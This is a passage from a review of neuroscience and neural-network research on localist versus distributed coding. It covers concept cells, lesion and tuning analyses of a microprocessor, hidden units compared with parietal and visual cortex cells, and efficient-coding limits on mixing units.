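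An experimenter who tested words at random would also rarely identify the word a unit represents. If about 50 words excite the DOG unit, the first one to do so has about a 1 in 50 chance of being DOG. If that first word were FOG, the experimenter might well conclude that it was a FOG unit. If human concept cells work in the same way, the neuron found to respond to Jennifer Aniston may represent a different person.

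The recordings show that a unit in a localist code can respond to dozens of items. Units in a distributed code also respond to many items, so the estimate by Waydo and colleagues neither refutes nor supports a localist code. The numerical match is also loose, since fifty words out of 30,000 is 0.17 percent, about a third of the 0.54 percent estimated for human neurons. Both figures depend on what counts as a response, and any activation above the baseline is a more lenient criterion than five standard deviations.

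The human cells may also respond to additional items for a different reason. In the reading model, DOG and LOG are similar because they share letters. The Aniston neuron seems to have responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends* (Page, 2017, *Localist models are compatible with information measures*), and the two actresses are connected in a viewer's memory. A localist account of concept cells would have to explain why such connections partly activate a cell dedicated to someone else.

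### Whether recordings can separate the two codes

If a localist unit can respond to 50 words, it is hard to say what kind of recording would count against a localist code. Plaut and McClelland had already raised this problem in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), a reply to an article in which Bowers defended grandmother cells. Their example was a reading model from 1981, in which the word BLUR strongly activates its own unit but also partly activates the unit for BLUE. Most localist theories also assume several copies of each unit. In both localist and distributed codes, then, an item activates many units and a unit responds to many items.

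Bowers wrote in 2009 that the critical question was whether a neuron "codes for more than one thing", rather than whether it responds to more than one. Plaut and McClelland objected that he had not defined "codes for". They suggested that he was referring to where the network stores its knowledge. The 1981 model stores the fact that TIME is a word only in the connections between one word unit and its letters, so it can't recognize TIME without that unit.

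One possible test is to lesion the DOG unit. The reading model should then fail to recognize DOG but still recognize LOG, although the unit responds to both words. If the unit has copies, the researcher would have to remove them all, which is easy in a model whose design is known but impossible in a patient.

Plaut and McClelland also rejected a suggestion by Bowers that the 50 to 150 stimuli might all be the same person. If each neuron responded to only one of the U things a patient knows, a would be 1/U. Even if a were 0.2 percent, the low end of the likely range, the patient would know only 500 things, which is far too few.

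Plaut and McClelland's main objection was that it is unclear what counts as "one thing". People recognize a slice of toast even though they have never seen that slice before, so a localist theory needs units for classes of things. But toast varies in its bread, how it was toasted and what is on it. However many kinds of toast have their own units, some further difference that the units don't capture will matter in some situations. A theory could instead assign a unit to every slice a person has ever seen, and let many of these units together recognize a new one. The knowledge would then be spread across many units, and Plaut and McClelland would call the code distributed.

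Bowers has since maintained, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, that his critics attack a theory nobody holds. He defines the hypothesis as the claim that single neurons code for familiar categories, such as well-known people, objects and words. Bowers, Martin and Gale likewise argue in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments* that the issue is how the brain identifies familiar stimuli. On this view, the DOG unit can be partly active for LOG without helping to identify it, because the LOG unit is more active. Restricting the theory to familiar categories also means that a new slice of toast doesn't need its own unit, though it leaves open which kinds of toast do.

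### A localist network that looks distributed

Page defines a localist model as one in which every familiar item has one or more units that respond more strongly to it than to any other item. These units may also respond to other items. He used a simulation to show that such a network can produce the kind of recordings that neuroscientists had taken as proof of distributed coding.

The recordings came from a 1996 study by Abbott, Rolls and Tovee of 14 face-selective neurons in monkeys. Each additional neuron increased the number of faces the researchers could distinguish using the neurons' responses by about a third, so the number grew exponentially. If each face had its own neuron, that number could grow only in proportion to the number of neurons, so the researchers concluded that the code was "truly distributed".

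Page built a network with 110 units, one for each of 110 pictures of faces. He described each picture by 50 numbers. Each unit's input was a constant minus the distance between the picture shown and the unit's own picture, plus noise. The units competed with one another, and the network's answer was the picture whose unit first reached a fixed level of activation. The network identified every picture correctly.

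He then calculated how well one could identify a picture from up to 14 units, always leaving out the unit dedicated to that picture. The number of distinguishable pictures again grew exponentially, by 18 to 34 percent with each additional unit. The other units were informative because their activations depended on how similar the picture was to their own. In Page's example, a cell dedicated to his great-aunt would respond more to his grandmother, who looked like her, than to the wrestler Giant Haystacks. Its response would help to tell the grandmother from the wrestler.

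The 1996 study's reasoning implies that 100 of Page's units could represent at least 150 million faces and that their code must be distributed. Page's units are localist, so the simulation is a strong argument against that reasoning. But it also supports Plaut and McClelland's point, because Page acknowledges that the activations of localist units have many of the qualities of a distributed representation.

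Rolls (2016), in *Cortical coding*, still sees no evidence of grandmother cells in the many areas he has studied. He uses a graded version of a, calculated from a neuron's firing rates for a set of stimuli:

a = (mean firing rate)² / (mean of the squared firing rates)

A neuron that fires for only one of 68 stimuli scores 1/68, or 0.015, and a neuron that fires equally for all of them scores 1. Neurons in the inferotemporal cortex averaged 0.65 for 68 stimuli. After Rolls subtracted their spontaneous firing, the average was 0.33, still far above 0.015.

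These results show that none of the neurons he recorded fires for one stimulus and is silent for the rest, but the neurons could still be localist units in Page's broader sense. A unit that fires 10 times a second for its own item and five times a second for each of 67 others would score 0.99, even though its best item is clear. The units in Page's network averaged 0.85, so they would look even less selective than the monkey neurons.

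Page doubts that recordings could refute a localist code unless they covered a large proportion of both the cells and the items those cells represent. His favourite evidence for such a code is a 1994 study by Sakai, Naya and Miyashita, who trained monkeys to associate pairs of patterns. Some neurons responded best to the two patterns of a learned pair, and more weakly as the researchers changed the patterns. Page would not expect a fully distributed code to centre a cell's responses on learned items. But each of these cells responded to two patterns, so it would be localist for the pair and not for either pattern alone.

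The answer may also differ between brain areas. Cao et al. (2025) contrast neurons whose activity varies with particular facial features, found in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, with neurons that respond to many images of one person, found in the human amygdala and hippocampus.

### Transistors recorded while a chip runs video games

In the reading model, a unit that responded broadly could still have a narrow role. A selective response can also suggest a role that a unit doesn't have. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from single transistors to the circuits that add numbers and the registers that store them.

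Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its connections and built a simulation that gives the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. Jonas and Kording used it to run the first ten seconds of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and had no controls.

They first lesioned each transistor by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game:

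| Games that failed | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,565 | 45% |
| one | 186 | 5% |
| two | 200 | 6% |
| all three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Some of the 186 transistors in the second row are necessary for starting Donkey Kong but not the other two games. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that these are "Donkey Kong transistors", because they carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that happen to be essential for starting only one of the three games. Some of them would probably be necessary for a fourth game too. The lesions also only tested transistors stuck on. A transistor that is harmless when stuck on might still prevent a game from starting when stuck off, just as the effect of removing a letter unit depends on the value at which the researcher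 fixes its output.

Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched from off to on. While the chip ran Space Invaders, they compared each transistor's spike rate over the previous 100 time steps with the brightness of the pixel the chip had just displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Some were most active at one particular level, much like neurons in the visual system. Yet Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that none of the five examples they showed was directly related to the pixel's brightness.

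They suspect that the tuning came from differences between stages of the game. Suppose a transistor produces 20 spikes per 100 steps while the game loads and five once it is running, whatever the brightness of the pixel. Suppose also that 90 percent of the pixels are dark during loading and 10 percent are dark afterwards, and that the two stages last equally long. (All these numbers are invented.) The average rates are then:

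| | Dark pixels | Bright pixels |
|---|---|---|
| While loading | 20 | 20 |
| While running | 5 | 5 |
| Whole recording | 18.5 | 6.5 |

Over the whole recording, the transistor seems tuned to darkness, because most dark pixels appear during loading. Within either stage, brightness makes no difference.

Other methods worked somewhat better. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six combined signals, some closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are important parts of the design, but finding them revealed little about how the chip processes information. In a brain, nobody would have known which of the six signals mattered.

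### How far the chip's differences from a brain matter

Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs than a transistor. Evolution shaped the brain over a very long time, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. Jonas and Kording accept that these differences call for care in generalizing between the two, but they argue that many of them make the chip easier to study. It is small, has only one type of transistor and always behaves the same way, and a researcher can observe and change every part of it. If a method fails even under these conditions, they see little reason to expect it to do better on a brain.

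This reply is more convincing for the recordings than for the lesions. False tuning to brightness can appear in any system, with or without transistors, where the stimulus and a unit's activity both change with some third factor, such as the stage of a task. But neuroscientists can often prevent it because they choose the stimuli. Quian Quiroga and colleagues showed their pictures in random order, six times each, so a slow change in the patient's state could hardly have produced a response to Aniston alone. Jonas and Kording had no such control over the pixels, so their result is a stronger warning about recordings made during natural behaviour than about experiments with randomized pictures.

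Random order doesn't show what role a neuron plays. Jonas and Kording point out that a neuron can be tuned to something whether it calculates that thing, supplies information for the calculation or only receives the result. The Aniston neuron's response depended on the picture, but the neuron could be involved in recognizing her, remembering her or reacting to her emotionally.

The lesion results depend much more on the chip's design. Almost half of the transistors were essential for all three games, while brains and trained networks usually tolerate the loss of a single unit. More importantly, the chip is a general-purpose machine that reads its instructions from memory. Nothing in its wiring is specific to Donkey Kong, so it has no Donkey Kong transistor. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* also questions whether it is reasonable to look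 for one.

A trained network stores what it has learned in its connections, so its units can be specific to part of a task. For example, lesioning the ON units for letters impaired almost only the reading of words with the predicted letter. This difference from a microprocessor supports Lindsay's preference for trained networks as a test. Researchers still need to test a wide range of behaviour, since a lesion can look specific only because they tried too few tasks.

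Jonas and Kording also think their experiments could have been more informative. If they had been able to make the chip repeat a single operation, such as addition, the lesions might have identified the transistors involved. Starting from a theory would also have helped, because a researcher who knows that processors contain adders can look for one.

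## Hidden units that resemble cells in visual and parietal cortex

Training sometimes gives hidden units the same tuning as particular cells in the brain, although nobody designed them to match. If a unit developed this tuning because its network had to solve a certain task, the cell it resembles may help the brain with the same task. In 1988, one pair of researchers made this argument about cells in the parietal cortex, and another pair published a network that shows how the argument can go wrong.

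### Units that combine eye position with retinal position

When we move our eyes, the image of a cup shifts across the retina, but we can still reach for the cup accurately. The brain must therefore take the direction of gaze into account. With the head still, the calculation is an addition:

position relative to the head = position on the retina + position of the eyes

If the eyes point 20 degrees left of straight ahead and a cup appears 10 degrees right of the centre of gaze, the cup is 10 degrees left of straight ahead. People with damage to the posterior parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, often have normal visual fields but can't reach accurately for what they see.

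David Zipser and Richard Andersen published a network model of this calculation in *Nature* in 1988. A companion paper, *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations* (Andersen and Zipser, 1988), described both the network and the recordings that inspired it. The recordings came from area 7a, part of the posterior parietal cortex, in monkeys whose heads were held still. For each cell, the team first mapped the receptive field, the region of the retina where a stimulus changes the cell's firing. They then flashed a stimulus at a fixed point on the retina as the monkey looked in each of nine directions.

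The receptive fields stayed in the same place on the retina, but the strength of the response changed with the direction of gaze. One cell responded well when the monkey looked up or to the left, less when it looked straight ahead and not at all when it looked down or to the right. Most of these recordings took place in darkness, so a shifting background couldn't explain the effect. In a lighted room, prisms that changed the direction of gaze without moving the background on the retina gave the same result in 11 of 12 cells.

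Andersen and Zipser described a cell's response, A, as the product G × W, where W depends on the stimulus's position on the retina and G, the gain, depends on the position of the eyes. They never found a cell that signalled position relative to the head regardless of gaze. If area 7a represents that position, it must do this through the combined activity of many cells.

Their network learned to compute the same position. It had 100 input units for the retina, four for eye position, a layer of sigmoid hidden units, and two or four output units. It was trained with back-propagation, which works backwards from the errors of the output units to adjust every weight. After about 1,000 trials, the network's errors were smaller than 8 degrees, the spacing between neighbouring retinal units. Its hidden units had large receptive fields that stayed in place on the retina, and the strength of their responses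 changed with gaze much as it did in the cells.

A sigmoid unit only adds its inputs, but it can appear to multiply them. Suppose a hidden unit has a bias of −4. A stimulus in its receptive field adds 2 to the net input, and eye position adds 2 for gaze to the left, 0 for straight ahead and −2 for gaze to the right. (These numbers are invented.)

| Gaze | Activation without stimulus | Activation with stimulus | Increase |
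|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Straight ahead | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Right | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The same stimulus has a much larger effect when the eyes point left, because the unit is then on a steeper part of the sigmoid curve. The unit's activation is also ambiguous by itself, since 0.12 could mean a stimulus with the eyes straight ahead or no stimulus with the eyes to the left. With a bias of 0 instead of −4, the pattern would reverse, and the stimulus would have its smallest effect where the background activity was highest. Andersen and Zipser found cells with both patterns.

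The gain effect is not a distinctive result of learning this task, which weakens the evidence. Any sigmoid unit that receives both signals will respond to a stimulus more strongly for some directions of gaze than for others, even if its weights are random. Training did make the receptive fields simpler and smoother. Many cells in area 7a had similar fields, but the most irregular fields looked more like those of the untrained network.

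Some of the match also depended on how the network was set up. Andersen and Zipser divided the cells whose total activity changed steadily with gaze into three groups. In 28 percent, background activity and the response to the stimulus changed together, as they usually did in the network when training could adjust the biases. In 48 percent, only the response changed, and fixing the biases often produced such units. The remaining 24 percent resembled units that were common only when the output used a different code. Andersen and Zipser took this as a sign that the brain might use both output codes and that about half the cells receive inhibition that learning doesn't adjust. However, a good match is less surprising when there are several settings to choose from.

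The network never reproduced the 22 percent of recorded cells that responded best at one intermediate direction of gaze. Zipser, who had not expected any resemblance, later wrote that the hidden units could account in considerable detail for about half the neurons in the area.

The resemblance also provides little evidence about how the brain learns. In *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*, Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan trained a network on the same problem with reinforcement learning instead of back-propagation. The network behaved similarly to both the back-propagation networks and the neurons.

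### Bar and edge detectors in a network trained on shading

Sidney Lehky, who later led the study of 674 monkey cells, and Terrence Sejnowski built the second network. In *Network model of shape-from-shading* (1988), they trained it to determine the curvature of surfaces from images of simple geometrical shapes. The only clue was the gradual change from light to dark across each surface.

The network's units developed receptive fields surprisingly similar to those of neurons in the visual cortex. Neuroscientists commonly believed those neurons detected edges or bars, and nobody had previously associated them with shading.

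A cylinder shows why the two kinds of tuning can coincide. If light falls on a matt, upright cylinder from the viewer's direction, its brightness is √(1 − x²), where x is the distance from the midline as a fraction of the radius. The brightness is 1 at the midline, 0.87 halfway to the edge and 0.44 at nine tenths of the way, so the image is a bright vertical stripe that fades on both sides. A unit that adds up light from a central stripe and subtracts light from the flanks will respond both to this image and to a white bar on a black screen, so an experimenter who tests it only with bars will classify it as a bar detector.

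Understanding what the unit contributes also requires knowing its projective field, Lehky and Sejnowski's name for its connections to later stages of processing. For a unit in the first hidden layer, the incoming weights determine the receptive field and the outgoing weights make up the projective field. Two networks could contain units with identical incoming weights, one connected to an output that indicates a line and the other to an output that indicates a surface curving from left to right. The two units would serve different functions even though their jitterplots would look the same.

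The study shows that bar-like tuning is compatible with more than one function, so recording a cell's tuning isn't enough to determine its function. The bar and edge cells of the visual cortex might detect bars, contribute to judging curvature, or do both, and the study doesn't establish which.

The same problem affects the parietal network. Its resemblance to area 7a is evidence for a particular function only if networks trained on other tasks would not develop similar units. But a different task that combined retinal and eye position might well produce similar changes in gain. The parietal explanation is still better supported than a bar detector's label because, besides the evidence from tuning, damage to the region impairs the ability the model is supposed to explain.

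Descriptions of tuning have become far more detailed since 1988. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the monkey's cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate one. Each neuron had a "digital twin", a network trained to predict its responses. They ran 1.2 million photographs through each twin, and a language model summarized what the 15 most activating images had in common and, separately, what the 15 least activating ones did. An image generator then drew new pictures from these summaries.

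For over 96 percent of neurons in both areas, the twins predicted a stronger response to the pictures meant to excite the neuron than to 95 percent of natural images. Pictures meant to suppress a neuron worked for 97.6 percent of V4 neurons but only 56 percent of V1 neurons. Because all these responses came from the twins, the test would miss any error that the twins share with the descriptions. Even a perfect description of this kind covers only what excites or suppresses a neuron, not its projective field.

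### Finding face, body and scene units

The human brain has regions that respond more to faces, bodies or scenes than to other things, and many image networks develop units with the same preferences. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, point out that this is a very weak form of agreement. A unit counts as face-selective whether it responds only to faces or responds to everything but slightly more to faces.

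The study used brain scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people looked at thousands of photographs. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small volumes of tissue called voxels. Each voxel was about 1.8 millimetres across and contained a great many neurons. The study concentrated on the fusiform face area (FFA), the extrastriate body area (EBA) and the parahippocampal place area (PPA), which responds most strongly to scenes.

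Dipani and Ratan Murty searched networks for comparable units with the same images that had been used to locate the regions in the brain. The set had 288 greyscale images each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, and 144 scrambled images. They counted a unit as face-selective only if it responded more strongly to faces than to each of the other five categories, with a t-value above 7 in every comparison. The t-value is the difference between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference, and a value of 7 would almost never arise by chance in a single comparison. They then checked the chosen units on a separate set of 320 images.

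All 35 trained networks, which varied in design, size, training images and training goals, had units that passed both steps. None of the 20 untrained networks met the criterion for all three categories. With the threshold lowered to 3, the untrained networks had some selective units, but those units' preferences didn't consistently carry over to the new images. This contradicts some earlier reports of selective units in untrained networks.

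### Comparing responses image by image

For the main comparison, the researchers used 515 photographs that all eight people had seen three times. They averaged each person's responses over all the selective voxels in a region to get one number per photograph. They did the same for each network's selective units, using the layer that had best matched the brain on 485 other photographs. They could then correlate one person's 515 numbers with those from another person or a network.

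Brain scans are noisy, so even two people with identical responses would have a measured correlation below 1. The researchers corrected for this with the formula

corrected r = r₁₂ / √(r₁₁ × r₂₂)

where r₁₂ is the measured correlation and r₁₁ and r₂₂ are the reliabilities, which indicate how well each system's responses agree with themselves when the same images are repeated. If two people each have a reliability of 0.8 and their measured correlation is 0.76, the corrected value is 0.95. A network gives the same response every time, so its reliability is 1. The corrected value can slightly exceed 1 because the reliabilities are only estimates.

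They also compared patterns of activity across voxels or units instead of averages. For every pair of photographs, they calculated how far apart the two patterns were. The 515 photographs give 132,355 distances, and two systems are similar if the same photographs are close together in both.

| | Faces (FFA) | Bodies (EBA) | Scenes (PPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average responses** | | | |
| Correlation between people | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
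| Shortfall of the best network | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| **Distances between photographs** | | | |
| Correlation between people | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Shortfall of the best network | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The "best network" is a vision transformer trained on images and text, which had the highest overall score on the 485 other photographs. Its average responses correlated with people's at roughly 0.7. For scenes, it was slightly worse than the typical network. The typical network's shortfalls for scenes were 0.28 for average responses and 0.68 for distances, and for bodies they were 0.33 and 0.78.

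These shortfalls are large compared with the differences between some regions of the human brain. The EBA, for example, responds most strongly to a different category than the FFA does, yet its responses were more similar to the FFA's than those of the networks' face units were.

One possible explanation is that the test images had selected the wrong units. A second set, made from frames of colour videos, selected very different units in the same networks. Dipani and Ratan Murty therefore ignored the categories and searched each layer for the unit that best matched each voxel on the 485 photographs. On the other 515, even these units fell short by 0.22 for faces, 0.26 for bodies and 0.22 for scenes. Changing the selectivity threshold didn't eliminate the shortfall either.

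The researchers looked for specific causes by studying one person and one network, then tested their ideas on seven other people, ten other networks and new photographs. Three differences held up:

- Face units distinguished human from animal faces much more sharply than the FFA did.
- Body units depended more than the EBA on whether limbs were visible.
- The PPA responded much less to a scene when there were people in it, whereas scene units were less affected.

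An experimenter who had used only the original categories would have missed all three.

A regression that combines many of a network's units can still predict responses in these brain regions well. Removing all the units selective for a region's preferred category hardly affected the predictions, while using only those units made them substantially worse. The information needed to predict FFA responses is therefore spread over many units that wouldn't count as face units.

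The study is strong evidence against treating a network's face units as a model of the FFA merely because both prefer faces. It is weaker evidence about single neurons, because each voxel mixes the activity of many cells. Two populations with the same kinds of cell in different proportions would have different averages, and a unit could closely match some neuron in the FFA without matching any voxel there.

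### Face-identity units and human neurons

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, compared a network directly with single neurons. They showed the same 500 photographs of 50 celebrities to a version of VGG-16 trained to recognize faces and to patients with electrodes in the amygdala and hippocampus. The paper reports eight patients in one place and five in another. Of 667 neurons, 76 (11 percent) responded differently to different people. If the recordings had been pure noise, the same statistical test would have picked out about seven.

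Both the brain and the network had units that responded strongly to one person and others that responded strongly to several. The team counted a response as strong if the unit's average response to a person was at least two standard deviations above its average over all 50 people. This is much more lenient than the gap required of a localist unit, since responses to individual photographs can still overlap. Single-person units made up a larger share of the units in the network's later layers than of the human neurons. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the network only has to recognize faces, whereas the neurons' region has many other functions.

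In the two large layers before the output, 25 and 37 percent of the network units that responded to several people responded to people who looked alike by the network's measure. The same group had earlier found human neurons with this property. Such similarity could be a simple reason why one cell might respond to two celebrities, although it wouldn't explain a concept cell that links people through their shared history.

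A classifier could also distinguish 50 other celebrities using the activations of the selective units, which had been chosen with the original 50. VGG-16 had seen 23 of the original 50 people during training, but excluding them gave similar results. The units must therefore respond to features that distinguish faces in general, even when a recording makes one look dedicated to a particular person.

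To compare the two systems as a whole, the team calculated how much the neurons' responses differed between each pair of people, did the same for each layer of the network, and correlated the two sets of differences. The correlation was significant for the later layers. This analysis used the 45 possible pairs of the ten people who excited the most neurons, and using all 50 people gave a similar pattern. In a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, 53 recording sites matched the middle and later layers.

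Wang and colleagues' result sounds more favourable to networks than Dipani and Ratan Murty's 2026 result, but the two studies used different standards. Wang and colleagues tested whether the similarity was greater than with the faces' labels shuffled. Dipani and Ratan Murty tested whether it was as great as the similarity between two people. A correlation of 0.7 over 515 photographs would easily pass the first test but fail the second.

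Wang and colleagues also compared populations, so their result doesn't pair individual units with individual neurons. Even if both systems contain single-person units, those units could play very different roles. For example, the human neurons' role in memory has no obvious counterpart in a network that only names faces.

### Mixing units without changing what a network computes

Pairing one unit with one neuron faces a more basic problem. Suppose two hidden units respond to a face and a house as in the first two columns below. We can replace them with two mixtures of their activations:

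| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| House | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

Mixture 1 is 0.71 times unit 1 minus 0.71 times unit 2, and mixture 2 is the same with a plus sign. The next layer can recover unit 1 exactly by adding 0.71 times each mixture, so the network's output needn't change at all. In general, if h is the set of activations, R is a rotation and W holds the next layer's weights, then

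(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

because RᵀR leaves everything as it was. The rotation also preserves the distance between the two patterns, which is 1.41 in both versions. A comparison based on all the distances in a layer would therefore give both versions the same score, although one has a face unit and a house unit and the other has a unit that responds equally to both.

If mixtures of units are as good as the units themselves, there is no reason to expect any single unit to correspond to a neuron. The random rotations in Network Dissection and in the lesion study by Zhou and colleagues suggested that the units of some image networks are special, because mixtures of them matched fewer concepts and removing the mixtures caused less specific damage. *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?* (Robinson and Bonner, 2025) applied a similar test to predictions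 of brain activity.

They first fitted a regression that predicted one person's brain scans from all the units of a layer. They then kept only the units with the largest weights, fitted the regression again and measured how well it predicted responses to new images. They repeated the procedure with random rotations of the layer, which replace the original units with random mixtures of them. If a small set of original units predicts brain responses better than an equally small set of mixtures, the useful information is concentrated in particular units.

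Robinson and Bonner found specialized units in some networks but not all. Some of the clearest specialization was in vision transformers, at points where no activation function follows. This doesn't fit the many theories that attribute specialized units to the activation function, which acts on each unit separately and so makes single units different from mixtures of units. With the same transformer design, training on images paired with text, or on images without labels, produced more specialized units than training to name the objects in ImageNet.

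One explanation they discuss but didn't test is that common training methods keep a separate record of recent changes for each weight, which could favour changes that line up with individual units. If this is correct, some units are special because of how the network learned, not because its task required them.

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, note that the number of neurons in the neocortex can vary between people by up to a factor of two, so even two human brains cannot be matched strictly neuron for neuron. They propose comparing a network with a brain using the strictest method that still maps one brain accurately onto another.

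In one test, researchers trained copies of an artificial network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. Matching individual units predicted one copy's responses from another's less accurately than linear regression did, and it was also worse at telling the layers apart. Before the activation function was applied, however, each layer's responses in one copy were close to a weighted mixture of the responses in another. The most successful method overall undid the activation function, mixed the units and applied the function again. If even two networks with the same design and task don't match unit by unit, a poor match between single units and neurons isn't good evidence that a network works differently from a brain.

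### When an efficient code fixes each unit's tuning

Mixture 1 in the table has an activation of −0.71 for a house. A neuron couldn't respond like this, because a firing rate can't be negative. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, use this fact to work out when mixing is impossible.

They consider populations that carry the information a task needs at the lowest cost. In a simple version, the responses z to each input must allow a linear readout W to produce the required output y:

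minimize (average of |z|²) + λ|W|², subject to Wz = y and z ≥ 0

The first term penalizes firing, the second penalizes strong connections, and λ sets their relative importance. A rotation changes neither term, so if all the rotated activations are still 0 or higher, the rotated population is an equally good solution with different tuning. If every rotation makes some activation negative, only the original tuning is possible.

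In the face and house example, each unit is silent when the other is active, so even a slight rotation makes an activation negative. The only alternative is to swap the two units. The result is different if the units' responses always overlap:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Rotated unit 1 | Rotated unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0 |
| House | 0.5 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Both versions are equally efficient and carry the same information, but unit 2 responds to faces at half strength in the first and only to houses in the second. A researcher who found the second version might describe unit 2 as a perfectly selective house cell, although an equally efficient brain could have had no such cell.

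Dorrell and his co-authors prove a general condition for unique tuning. Plot the population's response to each input as a point, with one axis per neuron, and draw the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. Then consider the ellipses

E = {m + x : xᵀF⁻¹x = 1}

where m is the average response and F is a positive definite matrix whose diagonal entries are the squares of the neurons' average responses. Each such ellipse is centred on the average response and just reaches the point where each neuron falls silent. If the shape contains at least one of these ellipses, and a technical condition on where their boundaries meet also holds, every equally good solution has the same set of tuning curves. The neurons can trade places but can't mix. Roughly speaking, the neurons' responses must be different enough that most combinations of high and low activity occur.

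The condition gives sensible results for cells that represent location. Two place cells, each active in one part of a space, have fixed tuning if their preferred places are far enough apart, but their tuning can mix if the places overlap too much. Dorrell and colleagues also apply the condition to grid cells, which are active at locations arranged in a regular lattice. Grid cells come in groups, called modules, that differ in lattice spacing. The theory predicts that cells from two modules should keep separate tuning unless the spatial frequency of one lattice is close to a whole-number multiple of the other's. Other theories suggest that efficient codes avoid such ratios, which would explain why the brain has separate modules.

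The proof applies to optimal populations, and how close real ones come to optimal is an open question. The framework assumes at least as many neurons as inputs, and checking the condition is often computationally infeasible for large populations. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so failing it doesn't prove that the tuning is arbitrary.

The networks that Thobani and colleagues compared illustrate these limits. Their activation function never produced negative values, but their units still didn't match one another well. Ruling out negative activations is evidently not enough if training doesn't reach an optimal solution or if the units' responses are too similar. It is one way to make single units special, but apparently not the only one, since the specialized transformer units can have negative activations.

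### The case for recording single neurons

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, use these results to defend the study of single neurons. They argue that a few biological constraints remove most of the freedom to rearrange a network. Limited energy prevents neurons from scaling their activity up or down arbitrarily, and firing rates cannot be negative, which limits how neurons' activity can be mixed. Pressure to keep connections short and the differences between cell types even restrict which neurons can be swapped. A neuron's tuning may therefore reflect the method the brain uses to solve a task.

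They illustrate this with a small network that Jarvis and colleagues had studied. The network classifies four points by whether exactly one of two inputs is on (XOR). A third input also differs between the two classes, by an amount Δ. When Δ is large, the network relies on the third input and needs just two hidden units. When Δ is small, it develops four hidden units, each responding to one of the points. The task and the correct answers are the same in both cases, but recording the hidden units shows which method the network has learned. Whittington and Dorrell calculate that the difference in energy between the two solutions can explain the switch.

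Whittington and Dorrell also argue that looking only at populations can hide a difference in function. When a rat explores an open space, the combined activity of its place cells looks very similar to that of its grid cells after standard methods reduce both to a few dimensions. Individual place cells and grid cells look completely different, which helped researchers recognize that place cells serve memory while grid cells provide a reusable map of space. Whittington and Dorrell concede that other population analyses would also reveal a difference, and claim only that single neurons provide useful constraints.

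The XOR example works partly because the researchers know the task and both possible solutions, so a single-point unit indicates which one the network uses. Lehky and Sejnowski's bar-like units were harder to interpret because nothing in their tuning suggested that the task was to judge curvature. Whittington and Dorrell acknowledge this difficulty and describe their thesis as far from substantiated, particularly for vision, where neuroscientists don't know the brain's method and often don't know the task either.

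## Repeated viewing in visual cortex and in network models

"Familiar" can mean that an item was in a network's training set, like the familiar words in the short-term memory network. In studies of repeated viewing, it means that the viewer has seen the item before, perhaps only once and a few seconds ago.

A network with frozen weights can respond differently to items from its training set than to new ones, because training fitted the weights to those items. But if the network is also feedforward, an earlier showing of a picture can't change its response to that picture. Its activations depend only on the weights, the biases and the input, so the same picture produces the same activations every time. The response can change only if something carries over from one showing to the next, such as activity that keeps circulating through recurrent connections, weights that go on changing, or a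 mechanism that makes a unit less responsive after it has been active.

Responses in the brain can weaken when a stimulus is repeated, an effect neuroscientists call repetition suppression. *Repetition suppression* describes the first report of this effect in single cells, from a monkey's inferotemporal cortex. A neuron's response gradually weakened as a light flashed every two seconds for 15 minutes, then recovered fully after 15 minutes without the light.

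Kuravi and Vogels (2017), in *Effect of adapter duration on repetition suppression in inferior temporal cortex*, lengthened the first showing from 300 to 3,000 milliseconds and found no overall effect on suppression. Suppression had not already reached its limit, because several short showings did increase it. This result does not fit the simple explanation that the cells get tired, which predicts that a longer first showing would weaken the next response further.

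### Face neurons followed for weeks

Recording from the same neuron for weeks is difficult. In *Progressive neuronal plasticity in primate visual cortex during stimulus familiarization*, Koyano, Esch and colleagues (2023) followed 139 neurons for 7 to 37 days by implanting 64 fine, flexible wires in each of two macaques. The wires ended in the anterior medial face patch, a small part of the inferotemporal cortex where most cells prefer faces. To check that they were still recording the same cell, the team compared the shape of its spikes and its pattern of responses to 60 familiar pictures.

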